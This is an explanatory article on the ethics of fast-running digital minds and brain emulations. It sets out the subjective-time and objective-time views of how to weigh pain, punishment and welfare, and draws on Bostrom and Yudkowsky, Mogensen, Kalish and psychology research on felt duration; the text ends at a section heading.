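# Subjective and Objective Time for Fast Digital Minds: Suffering, Pain Relief and Punishment

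## What does it mean for a mind to run faster than a human brain?

In the ethics of digital minds, a mind's subjective rate of time is the speed of its mental life compared with that of a human brain. Human brains all work at about the same rate, so an hour of pain contains about the same amount of experience for any human. A mind that ran as a computer program could go faster, because a faster computer finishes the same work sooner. A person who ran as a program might live through a thousand years of thoughts and feelings in one calendar year. Anyone who wanted to treat such a person well would have to decide whether to count the one year or the thousand.

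The philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the dangers of advanced AI, asked three questions about fast minds in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter that was in draft by 2011. When the length of an experience matters morally, should we measure it by the clock or in the mind's own time? If a court sentences a digital person to four years in prison, does that mean four calendar years, which might be millennia for the prisoner, or four years of the prisoner's own time, which might be over in a couple of days? If a fast AI and a human are both in pain, is the AI's pain more urgent because the AI goes through more of it during each second of delay?

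Ordinary moral rules don't settle these questions, even if we extend them to machines. Bostrom and Yudkowsky hold that a mind's moral status doesn't depend on what material it runs on or how it came into existence, so we should treat an artificial mind as we would treat an exactly similar human mind in a similar situation. But no human has ever thought a thousand times faster than the people around them, so we have no human case to follow.

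### Emulations

The standard example of a fast mind is an emulation, or upload, which is a computer program that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to think and behave as that brain would. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a procedure in which technicians preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and scan them under microscopes. Software turns the images into a map of every neuron and connection. The technicians combine this map with a library that specifies how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, then run the resulting model on a powerful computer. The emulation might live in a virtual world or control a robot body.

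*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that produces the right outputs through the same internal causes as the original brain, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on somebody's diary would not qualify. It might imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if you asked it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would have the memory or report that it didn't.

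Nobody has emulated a human brain, or a mouse's. Zanichelli and colleagues find meaningful progress only in small animals such as worms, fish larvae and flies. Size is less of an obstacle than it was. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used a supercomputer in Shenzhen to simulate 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as a human brain has. But they generated the individual connections at random, within statistical limits taken from brain scans, so the model doesn't copy any particular person's brain. It also can't learn, because the connections never change. Even emulating a fly is still some way off. When videos of a "fly brain" playing computer games spread online in September 2026, Mineault (2026) explained in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that no one has uploaded a fly.

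The debate about fast minds also takes for granted that an emulation could be conscious. Bostrom and Yudkowsky suppose it. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively propose that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters, who gave a median estimate of 88% that brain simulations could in principle have experiences. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably has too many people who already take digital minds seriously. The same respondents gave a median estimate of 15% that the first conscious computer system would be a brain simulation, and 50% that it would be a machine learning system.

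This discussion focuses on emulations mostly because they isolate the effect of speed. If you run one emulation at two speeds, you have the same mind in both cases, and only the rate differs. It isn't obvious what "faster" would mean when comparing a human with some alien piece of software.

### The speed factor

The speed factor, k, is the number of times faster an emulation runs than the brain it copies. At k = 1 it keeps pace with a living human. Objective duration is how long something lasts by a clock that stays with the subject, which for an emulation means a clock standing next to the computer. Subjective duration is then

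subjective duration = k × objective duration.

Subjective time is how long the same stretch of mental life would have taken at human speed. Bostrom and Shulman use nearly the same formula, "wall-clock time × speed of computation".

| Speed factor (k) | One second on the wall becomes | One year on the wall becomes | Wall time needed for one subjective year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | a hundredth of a second | about 3.7 days | 100 years |
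| 1 | 1 second | 1 year | 1 year |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | 1,000 years | about 8 hours 46 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | about 11.6 days | 1,000,000 years | about 32 seconds |

At k = 1,000, a mind imprisoned for four calendar years would experience 4,000 subjective years, while a sentence of four subjective years would end after about 35 hours of calendar time. The bottom row shows the sort of speed that Bostrom and Yudkowsky think is physically possible, given how slowly nerves carry signals compared with wires.

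The top row is included because a simulation can also run slower than a brain, as today's brain models often do. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of the field, reports that one model of a human hemisphere needs on the order of 200 core-hours, on a machine with 768 cores, to simulate ten seconds of brain activity. That is roughly 16 minutes, or a k of about 0.01. The model has only millions of neurons, and there is no reason to think it has a mind. Neuroscientists already track this ratio as a simulation's "real-time factor", where a factor of 1 means that the simulated activity runs at the same speed as the wall clock. According to *Constructive community race* (2025), the brain-inspired computer SpiNNaker reached a factor of 1 with a widely used model of a small patch of cortex, by computing each tenth of a millisecond of activity in exactly a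 tenth of a millisecond.

Raising k lets a mind do more in the same amount of objective time, but it doesn't make the mind any smarter. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, whom Bostrom and Yudkowsky quote, asked whether a thousand years of life as a very fast dog would add up to a single human insight. The value of k is also defined relative to a biological original. For an emulation, that original is the brain it copies, but a system trained from scratch has no biological version that runs at k = 1.

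### What a fast emulation would notice

Suppose an emulation runs at k = 1,000 and watches a real room through a camera. Somebody knocks a coffee mug off the table. The fall takes about 0.4 seconds, which is six or seven minutes for the emulation. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe an upload that finishes reading the morning newspaper and sends a few emails while the mug falls. If a person took three seconds to ask a question, the emulation would experience those seconds as fifty minutes.

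All of this slowness comes from a mismatch between the speeds of the emulation and the room. It disappears if the emulation has no camera and instead inhabits a virtual world on the same computer, and both are sped up a thousandfold from human speed. A virtual mug that used to take 0.4 seconds to fall now takes 0.4 milliseconds by the clock outside, but the emulation also needs only a thousandth of the time to see the mug slip, wince and think about fetching a cloth. The virtual clock on the wall still advances by 0.4 seconds during the fall, and if the emulation has a simulated heart, that heart beats as many times as before.

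The emulation could not tell from the inside that anything had changed. Any test it ran would compare one process in the computer with another, and both would have sped up by the same amount. Its memories and its beliefs about how long things take would be the same as on the slow machine. To notice the change, it would need some contact with the outside, such as a physical clock or an email correspondent who seemed to take years to reply.

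In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen makes a similar point about time in general. If time really passed faster or slower, we would speed up or slow down along with everything else, and presumably we wouldn't notice. We can, however, notice a difference between our own pace and the pace of events around us.

Bostrom and Shulman claim that running the same computation in half the time produces the same quantity and quality of experience. This is a stronger claim than saying that an emulation wouldn't notice the change in speed. If it doesn't notice, that shows only that its beliefs stay the same, and Mogensen denies that this is enough to make two lives equally good or bad.

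### Subjective, felt and judged duration

In everyday speech, "subjective time" usually means how long something seemed to take. Subjective duration, as defined above, instead depends on how fast the computer runs the emulation, whether or not the emulation has any feeling or opinion about how much time has passed. Felt duration is how long an experience feels while it is happening, and judged duration is how long the subject believes it lasted.

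Judged duration is the easiest to set aside. Mogensen describes someone who is in pain for six minutes but believes before, during and after that the pain lasts no more than five. The mistake surely makes her no better off, since she still has six minutes of pain. Similarly, if an emulation at k = 1,000 had a pain that lasted six minutes by the wall clock, its subjective duration would be 100 hours, even if the emulation lost track and guessed 90.

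Felt duration is harder to define. Bostrom and Yudkowsky consider a stimulant drug that makes a person's thoughts race, so that more time seems to pass than really does. They doubt that the drug changes the speed of the brain's basic operations much, and think the brain probably just moves more quickly from one thought to the next. If they are right, k is still 1, and ten minutes on the drug have a subjective duration of ten minutes, however long they feel. They class the case as distorted time perception.

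Their example leaves open whether the drug changes how long the ten minutes feel or only how long the person thinks they lasted. There is some evidence that the two can vary independently. Mogensen cites experiments by the psychologist Sylvie Droit-Volet and colleagues, in which people reported how fast time seemed to be passing and estimated the lengths of sounds. For sounds of up to half a minute, the reports were unrelated to the estimates. For longer sounds they were related, so the independence may hold only over short spans.

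Mogensen uses "subjective duration" to mean felt duration, while Bostrom and Yudkowsky use it to mean something much closer to clock time multiplied by k. The difference matters for the emulation in its equally fast virtual world. By the formula, its subjective duration is a thousand times the objective duration, yet time seems to it to pass at a normal rate, as it does to us. Whether it also has a thousand times as much felt duration depends on what felt duration is, and philosophers have no agreed theory of that.

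Mogensen identifies a pain's objective duration with proper time, the time recorded by a clock that travels with the sufferer. All observers will agree on how much time that clock recorded, even though relativity implies that observers in relative motion can disagree about how much time separates two events.

### The Principle of Subjective Rate of Time

Bostrom and Yudkowsky answer the first of their three questions with the Principle of Subjective Rate of Time. Under this principle, whenever the duration of an experience is "of basic normative significance", the subjective duration counts.

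The word "basic" in the opening condition limits the principle to cases where the length of an experience matters in itself, and not because of something it leads to. Suppose a surgeon has a headache and gets to the operating theatre ten minutes late. The patient may suffer from the delay, but that harm depends on the ten minutes of clock time and not on how the surgeon experienced them, so the principle doesn't apply to it. The principle does apply to the headache, if ten minutes of headache are worse than five simply because there is more headache. It doesn't settle whether length matters in itself in a given case, which is a good part of the difficulty with prison sentences.

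This principle expresses the subjective-time view. On the rival objective-time view, objective duration is what counts when the length of an experience matters in itself. For an ordinary human, the two durations are always equal because k is always 1, which is presumably why nobody needed to choose between the views before. For an emulation at k = 1,000, the subjective and objective durations of every pain differ by a factor of a thousand.

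Bostrom and Yudkowsky "formulate (but do not argue for)" their principle, offering it as an example of the kind of ethical claim that fast minds would call for. The argument for it that persuades most people comes from elsewhere, and starts with a single life recorded in full and played back at different speeds.

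## If the same life is run at two speeds, is it equally good or bad?

Mogensen imagines a woman, Simone, whose nervous system contains nanoprobes from birth. The probes record everything her neurons do, down to the molecular level, until she dies. Engineers then use the recordings to simulate her whole life several times, setting the computer to a different speed each time. One run takes less than an hour, and another takes decades. If minds don't depend on any particular material and the recordings are detailed enough, each run creates a new person who has exactly the experiences Simone had.

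Suppose Simone lived to 80 and once had a migraine that lasted ten hours. On a run that takes 80 years, the migraine takes ten hours again. On a run that takes one hour, k is about 700,000 and the migraine is over in a twentieth of a second. Both times she draws the curtains, takes a pill, waits for it to work and gives up on it, in the same order and with the same feelings. Many people find it obvious that the two migraines are equally bad for her. From there, the argument for the subjective-time view goes like this:

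1. Every run contains the same experiences, and each life feels the same from the inside.
2. So every run is equally good or bad for the person who lives it, as far as that depends on how the life feels.
3. The pains and pleasures have very different objective durations on different runs, but the same subjective durations.
4. So the best explanation of why the runs are equally good or bad is that subjective duration is what counts.

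Mogensen puts the conclusion in terms of felt duration, but the argument works as well for subjective duration, which is ten hours for the migraine on every run. Mogensen also grants that something like the last step would be plausible if the runs were equally good or bad. (Other explanations of their equal value are possible, since the runs also contain the same number of thoughts and neural firings, and one could count those instead.) The dispute is over whether we have any good reason to think that the runs are equally good or bad.

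The claim is limited to how the life feels because speed can matter in other ways. If one of Simone's copies wanted to see a glacier in the outside world melt, she would do better on the slow run. If she wants her children to be happy, thinking twice as fast while they are happy doesn't give her more of what she wants.

Kalish (2024), in *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics that defends the subjective-time view, argues that experiences must keep pace with the simulated brain. Suppose a warlock slows every process in your friend's brain, and you then ask your friend a question. If your friend's experience didn't slow down too, they would experience hearing the question before their brain had processed it, and perhaps before you had asked it. We can avoid this absurdity by assuming only that a person's conscious reactions accompany the corresponding reactions in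 the brain.

Bostrom and Shulman claim that a computation run in half the time gives the same experience. If they are right, the fast and slow runs are equally good or bad. They also hold that running a program twice produces twice as much experience as running it once, so on their view repeating the computation adds experience but slowing it down does not. But they don't derive either claim from anything more basic.

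Vacchablogga's blog post *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) holds that if what it's like to have two experiences is exactly the same, they have the same intrinsic value. On this principle, a life run at two speeds would be equally good or bad if it felt exactly the same at both. The post also considers an opposing argument. A ten-minute pain can be described as ten one-minute pains in a row, so a longer pain is more pain, and more pain is worse. Vacchablogga replies that more pain is worse only if all else is equal, and here the subject's rate of experience differs. That seems right, but it doesn't settle the question, because the two sides disagree about whether a pain's length by the clock can make it worse even when the subject would never notice.

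### Could Simone tell the runs apart?

The obvious reason to think the runs are equally good or bad is that Simone couldn't tell which one she was in. Mogensen accepts that in some sense she couldn't tell, but thinks that sense is hard to define without assuming the answer.

Two experiences can seem the same at the end even though one is worse. Six minutes of pain are clearly worse than one minute of pain with false memories of having been in pain for the previous five, but in the last minute you couldn't tell which had happened to you. So if two experiences are to count as equally good or bad because they seem the same, they have to match all the way through. Roughly, neither subject should be able to know at any point, from how things feel to her then, that her experience has a feature the other lacks at the same point.

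But whether the two runs can be told apart depends on how we match points in one with points in the other. If we match them by a clock that starts when each life starts, the runs are easy to tell apart, because half an hour in, Simone is 40 in the one-hour run and a newborn in the 80-year run. If we match them by stage of life, comparing Simone at 40 with Simone at 40, the runs are indistinguishable throughout. Mogensen points out that matching by the clock presupposes objective time and matching by stage of life presupposes subjective time, so neither can settle which kind of time matters.

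We could try to avoid the choice by asking only that there be some way to pair off the moments of the two experiences, one to one, such that the subject couldn't tell any moment from its partner. Simone's runs pass this test. Unfortunately, so do some experiences that don't seem equally bad. Mogensen describes a mind that is in pain, at a constant intensity, for exactly one second. It has almost no memory, only a buffer of a few milliseconds, and it stops existing when the second is up. Now take the same mind with the same pain for two seconds, and pair the moments using the function

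f(t) = 2t.

Each moment of the short pain is paired with exactly one moment of the long pain, and the two feel the same. For example, the moment 0.3 seconds into the short pain is paired with the moment 0.6 seconds into the long one. This test finds no difference between the two pains, but surely the two-second pain is worse, because it feels the same at every moment and there is twice as much of it.

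But a one-to-one pairing doesn't show that two things are equally long. You can pair the numbers between 0 and 1 with the numbers between 0 and 2 in the same way, although the second range is twice as long. A reader made this comparison under *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen's summary of the argument for the Effective Altruism Forum. Mogensen replied that the test for experiences is stricter, because the subject must also be unable to tell the paired moments apart. That is true of most experiences, but in a perfectly uniform pain every moment is like every other, so any pairing meets the extra condition.

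So being unable to tell two experiences apart, in this sense, doesn't guarantee that they are equally bad. But if the mind runs at the same speed in both cases, the two-second pain also has twice the subjective duration. A computer that takes a billion steps in the first case takes two billion in the second. Both views therefore count the longer pain as twice as bad, and the example gives no reason to prefer the objective-time view to the subjective one.

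A case like Simone's would spread the one-second pain's billion steps over two seconds by running the computer at half speed. It's much less obvious that this makes the pain worse, and anyone who thinks Simone's runs are equally good or bad will deny it. A defender of the subjective-time view can therefore give up the general rule about indistinguishable experiences and keep a narrower one, that experiences are equally good or bad if they're indistinguishable and come from the same processing.

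But a pain might involve no processing, only a single state that lasts for one second or for two. The longer pain seems worse, and there are no extra steps to explain why. Kalish lists static mental states among the problems that the thesis doesn't solve. Anyone who denies that a mind frozen in one state feels anything has to say the same about an emulation on a paused computer.

### Do models of the mind leave time out?

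Another argument that the two runs are equally good or bad relies on the definition of computation. Theorists define a computation using a Turing machine, an idealised device that moves from one configuration to the next according to fixed rules. The definition specifies the order of the configurations but not how long the machine spends in each. If a mind is that kind of computation, then it seems that the time a run takes can't affect the mind, and so can't affect how good or bad its experiences are.

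Mogensen thinks this reads too much into a gap in the model. Critics of the computational theory of mind have long complained that it leaves out time, because a full account of thinking should explain how mental processes unfold in time as well as their order. Defenders usually reply that you can add assumptions about how long the brain takes to perform each operation. Neither side concludes that timing doesn't matter to the mind just because the theory omits it.

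A commenter on an earlier version of the paper tried to make the argument without mentioning computation. Imagine two identical brains that go through the same physical events, one at twice the speed, so that signals travel twice as fast and the gaps between firings are half as long. The commenter thought that any plausible theory should assign the same value to both brains' experiences. Mogensen replied that if this view rests on some other model of the mind that omits time, the same objection applies to that model, and that experience does unfold in time. Mogensen claimed only to remove one reason for thinking that the two brains are equally well off, not to show that they aren't, and agreed that we might doubt whether the way experience unfolds in clock time matters ethically.

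It's also possible to put time into the model and still get the result that the commenter wanted. Let x be the complete state of a brain, and let F be the rule that gives the rate at which each part of it changes:

dx/dt = F(x).

Running the same brain k times as fast multiplies every rate by k, so if the original brain is in state x(t) at time t, the fast one is in state x(kt). The order in which neurons fire and the ratios between delays are the same at every speed. Defenders of the objective-time view therefore have to claim that timing relative to something outside the brain matters to experience, not just that timing matters, and it's hard to see why a pain should get worse because of that comparison.

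Some computations do depend on outside timing. A program that controls a car's airbag fails if it gives the right answer a second late. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) describe a proposal to make correct timing part of what defines such a computation. They think this calls for a richer notion of computation but doesn't threaten the basic idea that minds are computational. Outside timing would matter for an emulation with a robot body, but it makes no difference to Simone, because the signals from her eyes and ears speed up along with everything else.

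### A headache at a thousandth of the speed

We can test the objective-time view more directly by slowing an emulation down. Suppose it has a one-minute headache at k = 1, and we run the same minute of its life at k = 0.001. The headache takes 16 hours and 40 minutes of objective time. The emulation still thinks "not again" once, rubs its forehead once, and remembers the headache as lasting about a minute. On the objective-time view, if the intensity is the same, the slow headache is a thousand times worse.

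Oddly, this would mean that a technician who moved the emulation to an old, slow computer during a headache would seriously harm it, even though it would not notice any difference. The same move during a pleasant experience would greatly benefit it. If Simone's life was a happy one, the 80-year run would contain about 700,000 times as much happiness as the one-hour run, and slowing down happy emulations would be an easy way to do good.

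Kalish tests the objective-time view in the other direction, with a game from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*. You wake up in an arcade as someone lifts a headset off you, and learn that your whole life so far was a game that took a few minutes. Kalish compares this with two other games of the same length. One gives you a few ordinary minutes that feel as good, on average, as your life did. The other starts by giving you false memories of having lived for decades. All three contain the same total welfare if we add it up by clock time, yet the game that contained your life seems to matter far more than the others. Kalish also wouldn't accept half a second of agony that contained a million subjective years to avoid one ordinary second of the same agony, though that would be a good trade on the objective-time view.

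These reactions may be weak evidence. When you imagine the slowed headache, you probably imagine having it, and from the inside it lasts only a minute. Somebody who watched the emulation's face on a screen would see it wince for most of a day, and from that view the thought that something bad goes on all day seems less silly. Kalish also admits to having no principle that fully explains the intuition about the arcade game. At each moment in the fast life you feel as good or as bad as you would at the matching moment in a slow one, so it's hard to see which moments could contain the extra value. Later memories of a long life can't provide it either, because the false memories would then add just as much.

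A defender of the objective-time view might say that pain becomes less intense when a mind slows down. If intensity fell by a factor of a thousand, this would exactly cancel the extra length, and the slow headache would be no worse than the original. Mogensen allows that speed might affect intensity, but there is no sign of this in the slowed run. If asked to rate its pain from one to ten, the emulation would give the same number as before, for the same reasons. If intensity varies with speed in exactly the proportion needed to cancel the change in length, and the subject never notices, this position begins to look like a restatement of the subjective-time view.

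These cases count against the objective-time view more than against Mogensen. In the 2023 version of the paper, he says that he gives no positive argument for measuring pain in objective time, although he finds that position "a lot more plausible than it might initially appear". He also gives some credence to the idea that neither kind of duration fundamentally matters, and that longer pains are worse for reasons that have nothing essential to do with time.

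### Slower steps and longer gaps

You can make a computer run the same program more slowly by slowing each step or by lengthening the delay between steps. Turning down a processor's clock speed lengthens the delay. A reader who replied to Mogensen's forum post pointed out that the signals still cross the chip about as fast as before. The reader thought that the longer delay mattered no more than a period of unconsciousness.

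To see how this affects the objective-time view, suppose a one-minute headache takes a billion steps, though a real emulation would need far more. In the table, "active" means that signals are moving through the chip.

| How the headache runs | Active time per step | Waiting time per step | Total time | Total active time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 20 nanoseconds | 40 nanoseconds | 1 minute | 20 seconds |
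| A thousand times slower, with slower steps | 20 microseconds | 40 microseconds | 16 hours 40 minutes | about 5 hours 33 minutes |
| A thousand times slower, with longer gaps | 20 nanoseconds | 59.98 microseconds | 16 hours 40 minutes | 20 seconds |

If experience happens only during the active time, longer gaps add no pain. Even on the objective-time view, the headache in the bottom row is then no worse than the original, while the headache with slower steps is a thousand times worse. But the two slow computers could start and finish the headache together and show the same wince on their screens all day. It would be very strange if one emulation were a thousand times worse off than the other because its signals took longer to cross a chip.

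If waiting time also counts, both slow headaches are a thousand times worse than the original. We then need to say what happens during a long wait. Campero and colleagues repeat two questions from an earlier work by their co-author Derek Shiller. If we pause a computation halfway through an experience and leave it for a thousand years, does the experience last a thousand years, or does the subject feel nothing in between? And if a computer sits motionless for centuries between ticks of its clock, do its experiences stop between ticks?

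A paused emulation presumably feels nothing, as in dreamless sleep, and resumes where it stopped when the program restarts. It's hard to believe that it suffered for a thousand years because someone paused it during a headache rather than just after. But a computer whose clock ticks once every thousand years simply pauses after every step, and an ordinary slow processor does the same with much shorter pauses. Nobody has suggested a length at which a pause stops being like sleep and becomes part of the headache.

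One could reply that the experience continues through the wait because the computer's memory still holds the relevant state. Mogensen similarly suggests that human consciousness might work like a liquid crystal display, which holds each picture until the next refresh. Anyone who accepts this reply for a wait of 40 nanoseconds, which is easy to do, must also accept the thousand years of headache to be consistent.

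The waits also affect the argument about Simone, which assumes that her experiences fill far more time on the slow run than on the fast one. Mogensen notes that someone could reject this assumption if conscious experience came in short bursts with unconscious gaps between them. If only the gaps get longer on the slow run, both runs contain the same objective duration of experience. The runs can then be equally good or bad on both views, so Simone's case would be no evidence for either.

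Michael St. Jules, whose comments Kalish discusses, raised the further problem that each of these bursts might last no time at all. A headache would then have a total duration of zero, however many bursts it contained, so it wouldn't matter on the objective-time view. St. Jules suggested counting the bursts instead of adding up their durations, which would give the same total on every run of Simone's life. Mogensen found the objection interesting and compared it to the puzzle about events that have zero probability but could still happen. The objection is a problem for the objective-time view only if experience comes in instantaneous bursts, and nobody knows whether it comes in bursts at all.

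The extreme case of a slow run is one done by hand. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vasco relays an argument against conscious computers in which a person works through a supposedly conscious program with pen and paper, over as many years as it takes. You may well conclude that arithmetic could never produce a headache. But if you think it could, there is a question of whether the headache continues while the person takes a weekend off. The subjective-time view doesn't require an answer, because you can work out how bad the headache is from the finished calculation.

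### Adding up welfare along the subject's own thoughts

The subjective-time view gives more believable answers about slow and paused runs, but that doesn't explain why subjective time should matter. Kalish tries to provide an explanation. Let E(t) be how good or bad an experience is at clock time t. The usual way to find its total value is to add up these levels over clock time:

∫ E(t) dt.

Kalish proposes to add them up along the subject's own stream of thought. Let T(t) be how far that stream has got by time t, so that its speed is T′(t). The total is then

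∫ E(t) T′(t) dt.

For an emulation at a constant speed, T′(t) is k. Suppose a headache has a level of −5 and lasts one minute at human speed. Its total over clock time is −5 at k = 1, −5,000 at k = 0.001 and −0.005 at k = 1,000. With Kalish's formula, the total is −5 at all three speeds, because k cancels the change in length. During a pause k is zero, so the pause adds nothing to the total. It therefore makes no difference whether a slow computer has slower steps or longer gaps between them.

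Anyone could get this result by writing k into the formula, but Kalish gives two reasons why k belongs there. One is about what welfare is. If we think of people as containers for welfare, we'll want to know how much of it there is in the world, and it seems natural to add it up over clock time. But if we think welfare matters because it happens to someone, we need to ask how much of it happens to how much of the subject, and a fast mind lives more of its life in each second than a slow one does.

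When Kalish put this to Mogensen, he was asked why we should identify the subject with a stream of thoughts and not a stream of feelings. Kalish takes the point seriously. We can at least imagine caring about a being that had only feelings, but a being that had only thoughts and no consciousness seems hollow. And if the subject is its feelings, it's not obvious why the speed of its thoughts would matter.

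Kalish's other reason, which doesn't depend on who the subject is, comes from how we measure everything else in a brain. A slowed-down brain still processes the same dose of a hormone and fires the same number of neurons, only over a longer time. Suppose you took a snapshot every second of how much hormone the brain was processing and added up the figures. With the brain at a thousandth of its speed, your total would be about a thousand times too high. Kalish thinks we make the same mistake when we add up levels of pain over clock time. On this view, we should treat experience more like water in a pipe, where the amount that has gone through depends on how fast the water is moving as well as how wide the pipe is.

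This is a better argument, but it works only if pain is something that can flow. Kalish sees that a level of happiness seems to be more like a quality of an experience than an amount of something flowing. You could know everything about how a headache feels at each moment and still not know whether to add it up like a flow of hormone or like the temperature of a room, where slowing things down does mean more hours of heat. Kalish can "almost believe" the proposal, which seems about right. It shows that adding up pain over clock time is a choice about how to measure, not something we can read off from experience, but it doesn't show that the choice is wrong.

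### The analogy with intensity

A simpler argument starts from how we treat the intensity of pain. The same electric shock may hurt one subject more than another, and what matters morally is how much it hurts, not how strong the current was. In *The Subjective Experience of Time*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Schukraft (2020) holds that the badness of a pain is its felt intensity multiplied by its felt duration, and sees no good reason to measure intensity by how it feels but duration by the clock. Schukraft was writing about comparing the welfare of different animal species, but the argument would apply to emulations too.

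Mogensen replies that the analogy compares the wrong things. If you touch a hot stove, what matters is how intense the burning sensation is and how long it lasts, not how hot the stove is or how long your hand was on it. But you can still time the sensation with an ordinary clock. For a real parallel to felt duration, we would have to say that what matters is how intense a sensation seems rather than how intense it is, and Mogensen isn't sure that this means anything.

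This seems to be a good answer to Schukraft, but it doesn't help the objective-time view much. Suppose an emulation burns its hand on a virtual stove, and the burn would hurt for ten minutes at human speed. At k = 0.001 it hurts for ten minutes of the emulation's own time and about a week by our clocks. Both are durations of the sensation, so the rule that we should time the sensation and ignore the stove doesn't settle which to use.

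Schukraft estimated about a 70% chance that animal species differ in their experience of time in ways that matter morally. Mogensen would put the chance at 10 to 30%, but warns that these views are not very stable. They disagree about whether such differences would matter morally, not about whether they exist. Mogensen doubts that they would matter, mainly because of what felt duration turns out to be when philosophers try to define it.

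## What is felt duration, and would more of it make a pain worse?

Most people have felt time drag or fly, and the most dramatic reports come from people who thought they were about to die. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour told the researchers Russell Noyes and Roy Kletti that "it seemed like five minutes before the car came to a stop", though it took only a few seconds. In Noyes and Kletti's 1977 survey of 101 people who had been in life-threatening danger, 72% said time had slowed down and 61% said their thoughts had sped up (reported in Arstila 2012, *Time slows down during accidents*). Slowed time was more common among the 59 who had believed they were about to die (78%) than among the other 42 (63%).

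If the student had hurt a hand on the steering wheel, should we count the pain as lasting a few seconds or five minutes? Mogensen points out that the answer would matter outside emergencies too. People who are sad or in pain tend to report that time drags, and happy people that it flies. If felt duration is what matters, an hour of suffering is worse than an equally intense hour of happiness is good, because the suffering feels longer. Some philosophers, such as Jamie Mayerfeld, think that suffering outweighs equally intense happiness of the same length, and the difference in felt duration would explain why.

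### Does time really slow down in an accident?

Perhaps nothing feels slow during an accident and people only remember it that way. Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007), in *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?*, tested this by dropping volunteers backwards off a tower. They fell 31 metres in 2.49 seconds and landed in a net. Each volunteer wore a display on one wrist that switched rapidly between a two-digit number and its negative image. If the display switches slowly, you can read the number, but above a certain speed the two images blend into a uniform glow. The researchers measured this limit for each person on the ground and set the display slightly too fast to read.

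The researchers reasoned that if fear slows time the way a slow-motion film does, the volunteers should see more detail per second and be able to read the number as they fell. They tested 20 people and excluded one who kept her eyes shut. If vision had sped up by 36%, the volunteers should have got about 79% of the digits right. They did much worse, and no better than people who took the same test without falling.

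The 36% comes from a smaller test with seven of the volunteers. After watching somebody else fall, they imagined their own fall and timed it with a stopwatch. After falling themselves, they timed it again from memory. The average rose from 2.17 to 2.96 seconds. Stetson and colleagues suggest that frightening events leave richer memories, which make the events seem longer afterwards. But the fall actually took 2.49 seconds, so part of the increase came from guessing too low beforehand. The volunteers overestimated their own falls by about a fifth, whereas the student in the car was off by a factor of about a hundred.

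Arstila doubts that the volunteers experienced slowed time. They had watched somebody else fall safely, and they had time to adjust while a winch lifted them up the tower. The paper doesn't report that anyone asked them whether time had slowed. Arstila also thinks that sharper vision is the wrong thing to look for. If your eyes delivered more snapshots per second while your thoughts kept their usual pace, you would have more to take in than you could manage, and the world should seem too fast, like an action film with very quick cuts.

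The memory explanation also has trouble with the survivors' reports of rapid thought. If you have ten thoughts in two seconds and later remember the two seconds as a minute, you should remember thinking unusually slowly. Memory might also invent extra thoughts, but Arstila replies that some of the thoughts had effects. A jet pilot whose nose wheel collapsed on launch reported calling to mind, in about three seconds, more than a dozen steps needed to save the plane. Rapid thought does seem to happen, but surveys like these may make it look more common than it is, because they reach only people who survived, and quick thinking presumably helped some of them survive.

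Survivors mostly reject the memory explanation. Scientific American's *Why Time ‘Slows’ When You’re in Danger* describes a poll covering 280 such experiences, in which 87% of people thought the slowing was real and had happened at the time. This is weak evidence, because people misled by their memories would presumably be just as sure.

Even if time does feel slow during an accident, the experience need not last longer. Phillips (2013), in *Perceiving the Passing of Time*, considers a climber whose one-second fall seems to take ten seconds. It's hard to believe that she goes on experiencing the fall for nine seconds after she hits the ground, especially if the landing knocks her out. So if she is in pain on the way down, she is in pain for one second by the clock. Whether that second is worse than an ordinary second of the same pain depends on what it is for time to feel slow.

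### Felt duration in everyday life

Outside of accidents, psychologists usually study felt duration by asking people how fast time seems to be passing. Droit-Volet and Wearden (2016), in *Passage of Time Judgments Are Not Duration Judgments*, gave smartphones to 14 students and 13 people aged about 70. The phones sounded an alert eight times a day for five days. After each alert, the participants estimated the lengths of three short sounds and held down a button to produce three sounds of a requested length. They then rated how fast time had been passing when the alert sounded, from much slower than the clock to much faster.

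The ratings had no detectable relation to the estimates or to the sounds people produced. People rated time as passing faster when they were happy or absorbed in something, and slower when they were sad. The comparison is a little unfair because the sounds all lasted less than two seconds, while the ratings were about whatever the person was doing when the phone went off.

In *Emotional pictures and time* (Bratzke, 2026), 87 people looked at pictures for two, four or six seconds. In one half of the experiment they estimated how long each picture had lasted, and in the other half they rated how fast time had passed. Exciting or disturbing pictures made time seem to pass slightly faster than dull ones (5.32 against 4.98 on a ten-point scale), but the average estimates of length were practically the same (3.60 and 3.59 seconds).

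Felt and judged duration aren't completely separate. In a memory task reported in *Cognitive effects on experienced duration and speed of time*, people who overestimated how long a trial had lasted also tended to say that time had passed slowly. There is also some doubt about what these ratings measure. Mogensen cites a complaint by John Wearden and colleagues that people who report "fast time" have often just looked at a clock and found that it's later than they thought. They may have inferred that time passed quickly without having felt it pass quickly.

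For emulations, the bigger problem is that these ratings detect only departures from what is normal for the person. An emulation that has always lived at k = 1,000 in an equally fast virtual world would report nothing unusual. Mogensen proposes finding out what changes in a human mind when time feels slow, and then asking whether its normal value is different in another kind of mind. For example, if some quantity doubles when a minute feels like two, a mind in which it is always twice as high as in ours might live through two felt minutes in every minute. To use this method, we need a theory of what the quantity is.

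### Time feels slow when thoughts are fast

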